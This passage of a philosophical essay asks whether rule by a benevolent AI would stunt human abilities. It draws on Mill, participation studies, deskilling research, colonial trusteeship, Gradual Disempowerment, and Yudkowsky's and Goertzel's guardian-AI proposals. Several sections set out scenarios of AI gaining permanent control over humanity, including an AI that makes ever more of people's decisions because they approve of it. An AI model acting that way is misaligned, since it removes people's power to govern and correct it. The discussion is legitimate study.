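The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Mill had the effect backwards. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that politics tends to make people more biased and more hostile to each other. It turns citizens who have no strong opinions into something like football hooligans, who collect arguments for their own side and despise the other. He argues that they don't correct themselves because, unlike a driver who misjudges a bend, a voter who misjudges a tax policy suffers nothing for it. One vote almost never changes the result, so voters can believe whatever flatters their side.

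Brennan draws on the work of the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that Americans who often hear opposing views take less part in politics, while the most active people talk mainly to those who agree with them. This fits his picture of the hooligan. But like the studies that favoured Pateman, it doesn't show whether politics makes people partisan or partisan people are drawn to politics. Anyone who rejects the studies that favour participation for this reason should be equally wary of those that count against it.

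The experiments give Brennan's view some support. In the Chinese factory, workers who had held their own meetings saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese society than the other workers did. But they did not see more conflict between rich and ordinary people, and they thought better of their own factory's management, so they don't seem to have become more hostile in general. They may have noticed a conflict that already existed, just as a wife who starts to handle her own money may notice that her husband has been keeping most of it.

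Jurors are harder for Brennan to explain. Eleven of the twelve whom Gastil and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with their deliberations, and one jury was planning a reunion even though its members had argued. These jurors had volunteered to be interviewed, so they were probably happier than most. But a jury also differs from a campaign in ways that ought to matter. Jurors do not choose each other, they hear both sides, and their verdict can send the defendant to prison, whereas campaigners choose their allies and may never have to listen to anyone else. So Brennan could well be right about party politics and Mill about juries and parish offices.

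If so, it is unclear whether an AI ruler would improve people's characters or spoil them. It would end the contests for power that Brennan thinks do the damage, and most citizens of a modern democracy experience those contests more than they do jury service. But it might not end the hostility. People in the test case remain free to argue about taxes and about the AI itself, and people can hate each other without any share in government, as rival football supporters do.

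### From a little less to nothing at all

All these studies compare people who take part somewhat more with people who take part somewhat less. The jurors who went home early and the voters who did not attend the weekend in 2019 could still vote, stand for office and serve on a later jury. Nobody has compared people who share in final decisions with similar people who know that neither they nor their children ever will, and no ethics committee would approve such an experiment.

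Small effects from small differences in political participation do not show that total exclusion would have only a small effect. Extra vitamin C does almost nothing for people who already eat fruit, but sailors who got none for months developed scurvy. Participation could work the same way, with most of the benefit coming from having some share in power. It could also have little effect in any amount. The studies cannot show which is true, because nearly all their subjects already had some share in power.

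The Chinese workers come closest to an exception, since they lived under a government they could not vote out. Yet they became less deferential and more interested in politics after six short meetings, which counts against the view that people must be passive under a ruler they cannot remove. A defender of the AI can fairly say that local practice, in factories and elsewhere, might provide much of what Mill wanted from self-government. The AI might even offer more local practice than democracies do. As Pateman told Smith, "Employment is a vast undemocratic area of life within democracies", and the AI could let workers run their firms without giving up any of its powers.

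In a democracy, a worker who learns to speak up at work and comes to feel that she can influence the government is partly right. Under the AI, she might influence it by giving it information, but she could never overrule it or help to replace it. If she believed that she could, she would be wrong, and if she saw her position accurately, she would know that her new confidence was justified only at work. Researchers usually count a rise in political efficacy as a good result without asking whether the belief is true, but that question matters a great deal in this case.

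In her thesis, Pateman discusses Yugoslavia, which had tried something similar. Workers there had formal powers of self-management, including elected councils that ran their firms, while the Communist League kept control of the state. Large numbers of people served on the councils, but Pateman found that ordinary workers were on the whole fairly apathetic about them. Mill would have predicted this of people who govern small matters under a power they cannot remove. But the League also had influence inside the firms, and economic reforms in 1965 had helped to give experts more weight on the councils. The workers may have lost interest because they did not really run even the factory, and Pateman drew only tentative conclusions. An AI that left the factory entirely to the workers would give them more control than they had in Yugoslavia.

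## Do people lose abilities when AI does the work for them?

The studies of juries and factory meetings tested whether abilities grow with use. Mill's comparison with muscles also implies that abilities weaken, or never form, without use. Researchers can now test this by studying people who let AI do part of their work.

People often use "deskilling" to describe three different things. A pianist who stops practising loses a skill she had, a child who never has lessons does not acquire it, and another pianist may give up playing because she would rather paint and no longer needs the skill. We can learn little about how children acquire skills from evidence that pianists get rusty, and the pianist who chose painting has no grounds for complaint.

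### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that AI makes people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies but in only 22.4 per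 cent of the later ones.

If the AI caused this, very experienced doctors got noticeably worse after about three months of part-time help. But the number of colonoscopies in the study also nearly doubled over the same period, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take people off their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had without it a few months before. Perhaps the AI made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or the patients and working conditions were different.

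Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Over 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That final rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

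*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units for three years, and found that detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result welcome but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Detection rates may also be a poor measure of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI, perhaps because the AI drew their attention to trivial growths.

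Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. Their own doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A driver whose car has a parking sensor may look around less carefully when she borrows a car without one, then start looking properly again once she has sold her own. The Polish doctors may similarly have kept their skill but paid less attention. Yet doctors in the Japanese study also seem to have alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not get worse, so alternating cannot be the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it "an early signal", which is a fair description of the evidence that AI makes experienced people lose skills.

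### Pupils and programmers who were still learning

There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or computers. The researchers divided the classes into three groups. One practised with only books and notes, another with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was supplied with the correct solutions and the mistakes pupils often make, and it gave hints instead of answers.

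| What pupils practised with | Score in practice, compared with books only | Score in the exam, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the chatbot probably did harm because pupils copied its answers and skipped the thinking. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?", and they had a reason to copy because practice scores counted towards their grades. The chatbot's reply was correct only about half the time, but its mistakes are a less likely explanation, since pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems that resembled the ones it tended to get wrong.

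The pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, though their scores were no higher than those of pupils who had used books. So although the tutor more than doubled practice scores, it mainly avoided harm and did not make pupils better at mathematics.

Adults who choose to learn something seem to have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz, which Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, describes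 as nearly two letter grades. Participants who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored under 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

A much larger study suggests that this difference matters outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws on the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limits on AI. Skill grew more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite programming contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more and exclude those who use it to practise less. In the test case,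 government would have no equivalent of these contests, because nobody would ever have to govern without the AI.

### People born under the guardian

In the chosen version of the test case, the adults who voted for AI rule could lose the skill of governing from lack of practice, or give it up because they preferred to spend their time on something else. Giving it up would be a reasonable choice for people who had governed themselves and knew what it was like. Their great-grandchildren could not make that choice, because they would never have had the skill. They would be like the pupils, who had not yet learned the mathematics, rather than the doctors.

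Failing to acquire a skill is the most important kind of loss under a permanent guardian, because the people who lose or drop their skills eventually die, while every later generation grows up without learning those skills at all. Later generations would also find it harder to recover them. When the Norwegian doctors gave up AI, they could fall back on what they had learned before it arrived, and each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies. People who had never governed would have no such experience and, after a century, could learn only from the AI and history books.

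They might not notice what they lacked, either. If pupils cannot tell after a 90-minute session that they have learned less mathematics, people who have never seen a human govern are unlikely to know how well they could do it themselves. They might overestimate their ability, as the pupils did, or assume that humans were never capable of governing. In either case, their contentment would be weak evidence that they had grown up.

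A society could also lose abilities without noticing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data people now collect about AI at work show how workers use the skills they already have, but much less about whether newcomers are developing new ones. A hospital might have excellent results for twenty years because its senior doctors trained before AI, and discover only when they retire that their juniors never learned to work alone. The paper says that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, and that nobody has the tools to find out whether it is.

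### Handing over judgement

Finding adenomas and solving equations involve questions of fact, on which people can often defer to an AI without harm. Kant worried more about people who let someone else have a conscience for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software to classify and summarise them. It searched for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

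Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. A few regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

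Users gave a thumbs-up to the more worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general. Among the conversations users rated, the worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The ratings suggest that some people like being told what to do, at least at the time. A benevolent AI that measured its success by people's immediate approval might therefore make more and more of their decisions.

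This is evidence that people hand over their judgement, but not that they lose it. Sharma and colleagues say they measured outcomes, not capacities, and a man who sends a love letter written by an AI may still be able to write his own. They also deny that losing a skill always makes people less able to run their lives, and they too give the example of navigating by the stars. On their account, the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values.

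Political judgement falls partly on each side of that line. A woman who cannot follow a government budget can still choose a job and a husband by her own values. But she may be unable to judge whether her country treats refugees fairly, because that depends on what else it could have done with the money. That would be a more serious loss than a sailor's inability to find the Pole Star.

### From single skills to whole societies

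The studies that found harm mostly covered weeks or months, and all of them concerned skills that one person can use alone. Governing is partly a collective ability. A parliament needs members who can bargain, officials who report bad news and losing parties that give up office peacefully. Cleverness might not be enough for people to do these things together, and a country might do them fairly well even if most of its people know little about politics. Nobody has tested whether such habits fade when AI takes over the work, so the worry about whole societies rests on argument.

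Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both systems depend on human labour and thought. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies will then have less reason to care what its citizens want. Losing control in one area will also speed up its loss in others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

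The argument about abilities is based on "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them. A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years might stop hiring trainees now. Five years later it would have no young lawyers, so it would need the AI to draft contracts even if it drafted them badly.

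Evidence supports the first part of this argument. The American economy has long depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century about 60 per cent of its output has gone to pay for labour. The experiments on pupils and programmers support the idea that people learn less when a machine can do the task. The claim that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed is conjecture, and Kulveit and colleagues say that we have never seen what happens when societies do not rely on human work. Rich countries already support millions of pensioners who do no paid work, though those pensioners can vote and younger people's taxes help to pay for them.

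The test case removes most of the danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because the AI ruler wants what is good for people whether or not it needs them. But it does not remove the disinvestment in people's abilities. Even if the AI offered free courses in public finance, few people would study the subject if Mill was right, because their conclusions could make no difference.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, considers an AI much closer to the one in the test case. It acts in humanity's best interests, but the whole human race still ends up under a conservatorship, or court-ordered guardianship. Krook assumes that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people will hand over more and more decisions until it seems illogical to make their own. In this scenario, institutions then start to resist human decisions because the machine's are better,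 and people lose the ability to think critically, to decide, and even to care for one another because they no longer practice.

Krook gives evidence that people hand over decisions when a machine is better or more convenient. In insurance data, driverless Waymo cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and people already ask chatbots for medical and legal advice. But this does not show that they would hand over every decision. In one survey that Krook cites, people were willing to use a chatbot for advice on tax and traffic law but not on divorce.

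The argument also conflicts with Krook's assumption that nothing could make up for losing one's autonomy. If that assumption is right, it would not be illogical to make your own decisions and get worse results, because your autonomy would be worth more than better results. People might still hand over their decisions because they were tired or because everyone else had, but then superior intelligence would not have compelled them.

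Krook's main example of conservatorship is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 to 2021. During those years she recorded several albums and performed for long stretches in Las Vegas, so having a guardian did not stop her from doing difficult work very well. But she was 26 when the conservatorship began, and had already learned to perform and to live as an adult.

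## What happened when whole peoples were ruled as minors?

Krook's conservatorship over the whole human race has a partial precedent. Empires ruled entire peoples on the grounds that those peoples could not yet govern themselves, and often promised to leave once they could. According to the United Nations (2020), 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers in 1945, when the organisation was founded. Their history gives some idea of how guardians decide when the adults in their charge are ready to govern themselves.

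### Mill's exception

Mill argued against ruling adults for their own good, but he exempted much of humanity from the argument. In *On Liberty*, he limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which left out children. He also left out what he called backward states of society, whose members he regarded as in their "nonage", a legal term for being under age. He thought despots could legitimately govern such people if they aimed to improve them and succeeded.

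At seventeen, Mill joined the East India Company, through which Britain then governed much of India, and he worked in its London office until Parliament ended the company's rule in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes the contradiction between liberal ideals and colonial practice as particularly acute in the nineteenth century. Mill saw no contradiction, because he thought the right government for a people depends on what they still have to learn.

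In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill described a series of lessons, the first of which is that people who have never had a government must learn to obey one. He thought people who had been slaves would obey direct orders but could not yet follow a general rule when nobody was watching. In his view they needed a "parental despotism" that could compel them but seldom did, and left them to manage much of their own work. He thought the Incas and the Jesuits of Paraguay had governed this way. By 1861 he considered the British colonists of America and Australia ready for representative government, and India "still at a great distance" from it.

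Mill also saw that a government may bring a people through one stage in a way that makes them unfit for the next. He believed this had happened in ancient Egypt and in China, where the institutions that had civilised people left them without the mental liberty to go further. So a colonial despot has to teach people to obey without making them servile. Mill had little evidence that the British had managed this in India. He credited the Company with steady improvement in "prosperity and good administration", but British officials could have achieved both without bringing Indians any closer to governing themselves.

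Mill also did not think that foreigners were naturally good at ruling another people. He wrote that they learn slowly, and never completely, what an ordinary native of the country knows "as it were by instinct", and that they tend to trust whoever is most servile. Answering to voters at home may make them govern worse, because settlers, unlike peasants, have friends in Parliament. One people can keep another as "a human-cattle farm", he wrote, but cannot really govern it. He therefore preferred to leave India to a permanent body of trained experts, like the Company, with no duty except to the people they governed. Yet in the same chapter he calls responsibility to the governed the greatest security for good government, and his experts would not have been answerable to Indians.

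### From sacred trust to independence

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire, and wrote the comparison with guardianship into international law. In Article 22 of its Covenant, the League of Nations described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and entrusted their "tutelage" to "advanced nations", which held the territories under three classes of mandate.

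Class A covered the Arab territories, which counted provisionally as independent nations and would receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". In class B, which covered most of the African territories, the guardian governed directly but had to guarantee freedom of religion and suppress the slave trade. Class C consisted of South West Africa and several Pacific islands, which the guardian could govern under its own laws as part of its territory.

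The drafters mentioned an end to the tutelage only for class A, and even there they did not say who would judge whether a people could stand alone. Each guardian sent the League an annual report on its territory, and a permanent commission examined these reports. The commission investigated and publicised abuses, but Anna Stilz points out in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) that former colonial administrators often sat on it. Locke held that a parent's authority should aim at the child's maturity and then end. The League clearly accepted both conditions only for the peoples it considered most advanced.

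Iraq became independent in 1932, and Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan followed by 1946. No class B or C mandate became independent while the League of Nations existed. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League's Assembly nevertheless expressed satisfaction with how the system had worked and recalled the League's part in helping Iraq to "complete independence".

The United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system that had a clearer purpose. As the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* explains, the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government" and independence was now an aim for every territory. A Trusteeship Council could also examine petitions from the inhabitants and send its own missions, so it did not have to rely on the guardians' reports. By the count in *United Nations Trusteeship Council*, an encyclopedia article, the system took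 in eleven territories, ten of them former mandates. South Africa refused to hand over South West Africa, which became independent as Namibia only in 1990. The eleven left trusteeship as follows:

| Year | Territory (and guardian) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Togoland (Britain) | Joined Ghana |
| 1960 | Togoland (France) | Togo |
| 1960 | Cameroons (France) | Cameroon |
| 1960 | Somaliland (Italy) | Part of Somalia |
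| 1961 | Cameroons (Britain) | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon |
| 1961 | Tanganyika (Britain) | Now part of Tanzania |
| 1962 | Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) | Rwanda and Burundi |
| 1962 | Western Samoa (New Zealand) | Now Samoa |
| 1968 | Nauru (Australia) | Nauru |
| 1975 | New Guinea (Australia) | Part of Papua New Guinea |
| By 1994 | Pacific Islands (United States) | Micronesia, the Marshall Islands, Palau and the Northern Marianas, which stayed American |

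Eight of the eleven trust territories left trusteeship between 1957 and 1962. They are unlikely to have all become ready for self-government at about the same time, since they included places as different as Western Samoa and Ruanda-Urundi, and many colonies that had never been under trusteeship became independent in the same few years. The timing probably had more to do with pressure on the ruling powers. Independence movements had grown stronger, colonial rule had become more expensive to keep up, and newly independent states were pressing for change at the United Nations.

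Somaliland was the only territory whose trusteeship agreement set an end date. Italy had to leave within ten years whether or not it thought the Somalis were ready, and it left a few months early. The people of the Pacific Islands waited longest. When a United Nations mission visited Majuro, in the Marshall Islands, in 1978, a sign there read "Please release us from the bondage of your trusteeship agreement."

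In December 1960, the UN General Assembly rejected the idea that a people must qualify for independence. It adopted the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), or Resolution 1514, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. The Assembly declared that inadequate political, educational, economic or social preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, without conditions.

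The Assembly declared that colonialism "impedes the social, cultural and economic development of dependent peoples", though it did not claim that every people was well prepared. If that declaration is right, more years of colonial rule were a poor way to prepare anyone.

Being unprepared for independence could still do a country great harm. By most counts, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees when Belgium left the Congo in June 1960, and the army mutinied within a week. The Belgian state had governed the Congo since 1908, and there is little reason to think that staying another twenty years with the same policy would have made the country ready to govern itself.

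### Why guardians found their wards unready

Colonial guardians often gained by delaying self-government, whereas most parents would be worse off if their children never grew up, because they would have to support them for life. The worst case was the Congo, which was the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium until 1908. His officials held men's families hostage until the men delivered their quota of wild rubber, and by Stilz's account up to half of the inhabitants died. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was their trustee, which it could hardly have done if the islanders had been able to refuse.

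Even honest guardians had a personal stake in continuing to rule. Mill praised the Company's officials for making India the main work of their lives and staking their reputations on governing it well. That probably made them better administrators, but someone who has spent thirty years governing a country is badly placed to judge whether it still needs him.

Yet the guardians of colonised peoples usually both set the standard for self-government and judged whether it had been met. Under English law in Locke's time, by contrast, a son became free of his father's authority at twenty-one, and his father could not postpone the date by finding fault with his judgement.

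The guardians also held the posts in which people could have prepared for self-government. Mill thought that Englishmen learned public business from parish offices and juries, but for India he defended reserving the higher offices for officials who had gone out from Britain in their youth and worked their way up. He wanted the Viceroy "selected from all Englishmen". Yet he understood what holding high office means to a people, since he recommended opening the whole service of the British Crown to colonists in Canada and Australia. So after decades of British rule, few Indians would have had experience running a province, and their guardians could cite that inexperience as a reason to stay.

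Some colonial governors did try to give their subjects practice in governing. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders, partly to start bringing Africans into government. Massimo Renzo, in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* (2019), reports that Cameron's hope proved unrealistic. Under such arrangements, local rulers often answered in practice to the colonial power that had appointed them rather than to their own people, so they may have learned to administer but had little chance to learn to govern people who could dismiss them.

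Many colonised people learned politics by opposing their guardians. Mill himself had written that kindling a people's desire for good institutions is "a necessary part of the preparation" for them, though he was thinking of Italian patriots. Kwame Nkrumah was in a British prison when his party won the Gold Coast election of 1951. He was released to lead the government, and six years later the country became independent as Ghana under his leadership. Nkrumah and his supporters had learned to organise a mass movement without their guardian's help, so colonial rule had not kept them all political children. Their example counts against the strongest versions of the developmental argument, although they had a real prospect of winning and the people in the test case do not.

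Two large differences limit what we can learn about a benevolent AI from colonial rule. Colonial powers were not benevolent, and they were not far more capable than the people they ruled. They had better weapons and more money, but by Mill's own account they understood India less well than an ordinary Indian did. The AI in the test case understands its subjects and wants nothing from them. The colonial record is therefore good evidence about how guardians behave when they profit from their wards and also decide when to release them. It is a reason to distrust any real AI whose owners would gain from its rule, but only weak evidence about a truly benevolent ruler.

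A benevolent AI would not rule for profit, but it would still judge whether people were ready to govern themselves, and they would get no practice at governing while it ruled.

### Would kind and competent colonial rule have been wrong?

Philosophers have asked whether colonialism would still be objectionable without the greed and violence of real empires. In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that colonialism's root wrong was regarding the colonised as unable to manage their own affairs, which gave them the status of minors or mentally incompetent adults. They argue that this made the other wrongs easier to commit.

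Daniel Weltman, in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), replies that some terrible colonial ventures did not begin with this belief. When James I of England chartered colonies in Virginia, he claimed a fifth of any gold and silver for himself, but he expected the colonists to trade with the native inhabitants, so he must have thought them capable of striking a bargain. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had hit its consul, which would not have been much of an insult if France had regarded him as a child. If Weltman is right, colonizers sometimes began calling people children only after conquering them, as an excuse. A benevolent AI could also rule without this belief, by regarding its subjects as competent adults but ruling them anyway because it does so better.

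Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism, however benign, creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". She imagines parents who force their daughter to marry a drunken bully, realise their mistake, and then force her to leave him for a richer and more refined man. The second husband is better, but the daughter still has no say in whom she marries or how they will live.

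Most people never agreed to join the state they were born in. Ypi compares them to children in a family, whose lack of consent is less troubling because they will eventually take responsibility for running the household. A defender of the AI cannot use this comparison, because the AI's subjects will never take responsibility for governing.

On Ypi's account, an association can be wrong because of how it begins or how it works. Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), illustrates this with two examples that resemble the two versions of the test case. In one, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, governs it justly, and gives Canadians an equal part in the enlarged state's decisions. Its rule begins badly, as the imposed AI's does. In the other, a slave freely agrees to serve a kind master and is no worse off for it. He consented, like the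 people who voted for the AI, but many people would still object to the master's power over him.

Valentini finds these examples persuasive but doubts that Ypi can explain them. If ruling individuals without their consent wrongs them, then nearly every government wrongs its citizens, because hardly anyone in Sweden or Spain has consented to be governed. A policeman who stops an assault would also wrong the attacker. If instead the coloniser wrongs the people as a group, by ignoring its collective will, then taking over a tyranny would be wrong even if its subjects welcomed the change.

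One could say that outsiders must respect a society's will only if that society is reasonably just. But Valentini thinks many colonised societies were probably not reasonably just, and neither were their colonisers. She concludes that colonialism was abhorrent for many reasons, such as murder, racism and the denial of equal status, but that no further wrong is peculiar to it. She suggests people may feel uneasy about the Swedish takeover only because their intuitions come from real conquests, which are violent and predatory. This is a fair warning to critics of the benevolent AI too, because everyone's intuitions about despots come from human despots.

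Stilz compares three explanations of why the colonial powers had to leave: they governed unjustly, they denied their subjects representation, or they imposed institutions that their subjects could not affirm as their own. The first explanation alone gives no grounds for objecting to a reformed colonial government that protected basic rights. Stilz expects most people to object to such a government anyway, because people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them.

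Stilz prefers the third explanation, which has consequences beyond the colonies. She thinks a minority that can vote and is treated justly, but is persistently alienated from the state, has some claim to redraw the boundaries, though a weaker one than a people who also suffer injustice. She mentions Scotland and Quebec. Ypi puts more weight on equal standing, and sees no continuing injustice in Guadeloupe and Martinique, former French colonies whose residents are now full French citizens.

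The people Stilz describes as makers of their institutions resemble Mill's active citizens, but she does not claim that making institutions improves anyone. Her view is also hard to apply to contented people born under the AI. They may wholeheartedly affirm its rule, and so not be alienated, even though they had no part in making it.

Renzo agrees with Ypi and Stilz, against Valentini, that even benign colonial rule is wrong in itself, just as slavery is wrong under the kindest master. But he thinks Ypi's account is too broad, because it would apply equally to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which he regards as a different kind of wrong. In his view, a colonised people still exists as a separate political community, whose members obey its laws, pay its taxes and keep its institutions running, but they no longer decide what it does. He compares them to someone under hypnosis, who acts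 deliberately but on another person's decisions. The coloniser also has legal authority to do this, so the colonised have no right to demand that it stop.

Valentini asks whether colonialism wrongs the group or its members, and Renzo replies that it wrongs each member. Suppose that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what Renzo prefers. The outsider still wrongs him, because he wanted to decide the matter with his wife. Similarly, citizens who disagree about nearly everything can share an interest in deciding things among themselves, and a coloniser who overrides the group violates that interest. By this reasoning, an AI that took the final decision could not make up for it by giving most people what they wanted.

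Renzo adds that only people who are committed to deciding together have this interest. French citizens who lack the commitment would not suffer this particular wrong if another country colonised France. His objection is therefore strongest on the day a guardian takes over, when people still want to govern themselves. After a century of good rule by an AI, perhaps nobody would want to, and on Renzo's argument they would then have no complaint about the present. They could complain only if the AI had done wrong in letting the wish die out, or if they were worse off without it.

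## Could a benevolent AI raise humanity and then step back?

Some people who expect superhuman AI hope for a temporary guardian that would protect humanity through a dangerous period, give people time to mature, and then hand over its power. A parent's authority should aim at the child's maturity and then end, and in principle such an AI would meet both conditions. But people would have to become able to govern themselves while the AI governed for them, and someone would have to judge when they were ready.

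### Acting on what people would want if they were wiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat superhuman AI as a danger, worked out a detailed plan of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, while box B is his "volition", or what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would estimate the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where those wishes mostly agreed.

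Yudkowsky thought a friend should stop guessing at someone's deeper wishes once that person would no longer readily agree, because humans guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. The AI he proposed would go further and act on wishes that people would recognise as theirs only after long education and argument. It would be a guardian, since it could overrule what people now say they want. Yudkowsky argued that the wishes would still be their own, so humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god".

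The AI would first find out what people's wiser selves wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky also guessed that, in a good result, the AI would set a few "background rules" without managing the details of anyone's life. These would work like facts of nature, such as the fact that everyone now grows old and dies, and people could learn them all in a reasonable time and plan around them. One such rule might be that no weapon can kill more than a handful of people at once. A parliament under that rule could still tax unfairly or put a hospital in the wrong town.

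Yudkowsky did not want this arrangement to last for ever. He hoped it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he expected direct voting to take over "when people are grown enough to handle it". The AI would not need a special instruction to hand over to voting. People's present decisions always count for something in their volition, but they count for less when people would later be horrified by them. As people grew wiser, the gap between what they chose and what they would choose on reflection would close, and eventually their votes would decide. Yudkowsky warned that his thinking had already moved on when he published, and that he might drop the whole idea within a year.

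He returned to the subject in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), which criticises the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Machines called Minds run the Culture, and its people live in health and comfort for about four hundred years, much like the people in the test case. Yudkowsky objects that they never get any smarter. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. They play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on the results. He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who go to war beside a lion that could have won without them.

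Yudkowsky preferred that humans grow gradually into Minds themselves, with no greater minds overshadowing them. Something would still have to protect them, so he wanted the protecting AI to have no experiences, if possible, which would make it more like a mechanism than a rival. That might spare people the feeling of living in somebody else's story, but it would do little for their abilities, because people get no practice at decisions a machine makes for them, whether or not it is conscious.

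### A nanny with a time limit

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's plan would need astounding scientific breakthroughs, and suggested something cruder. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

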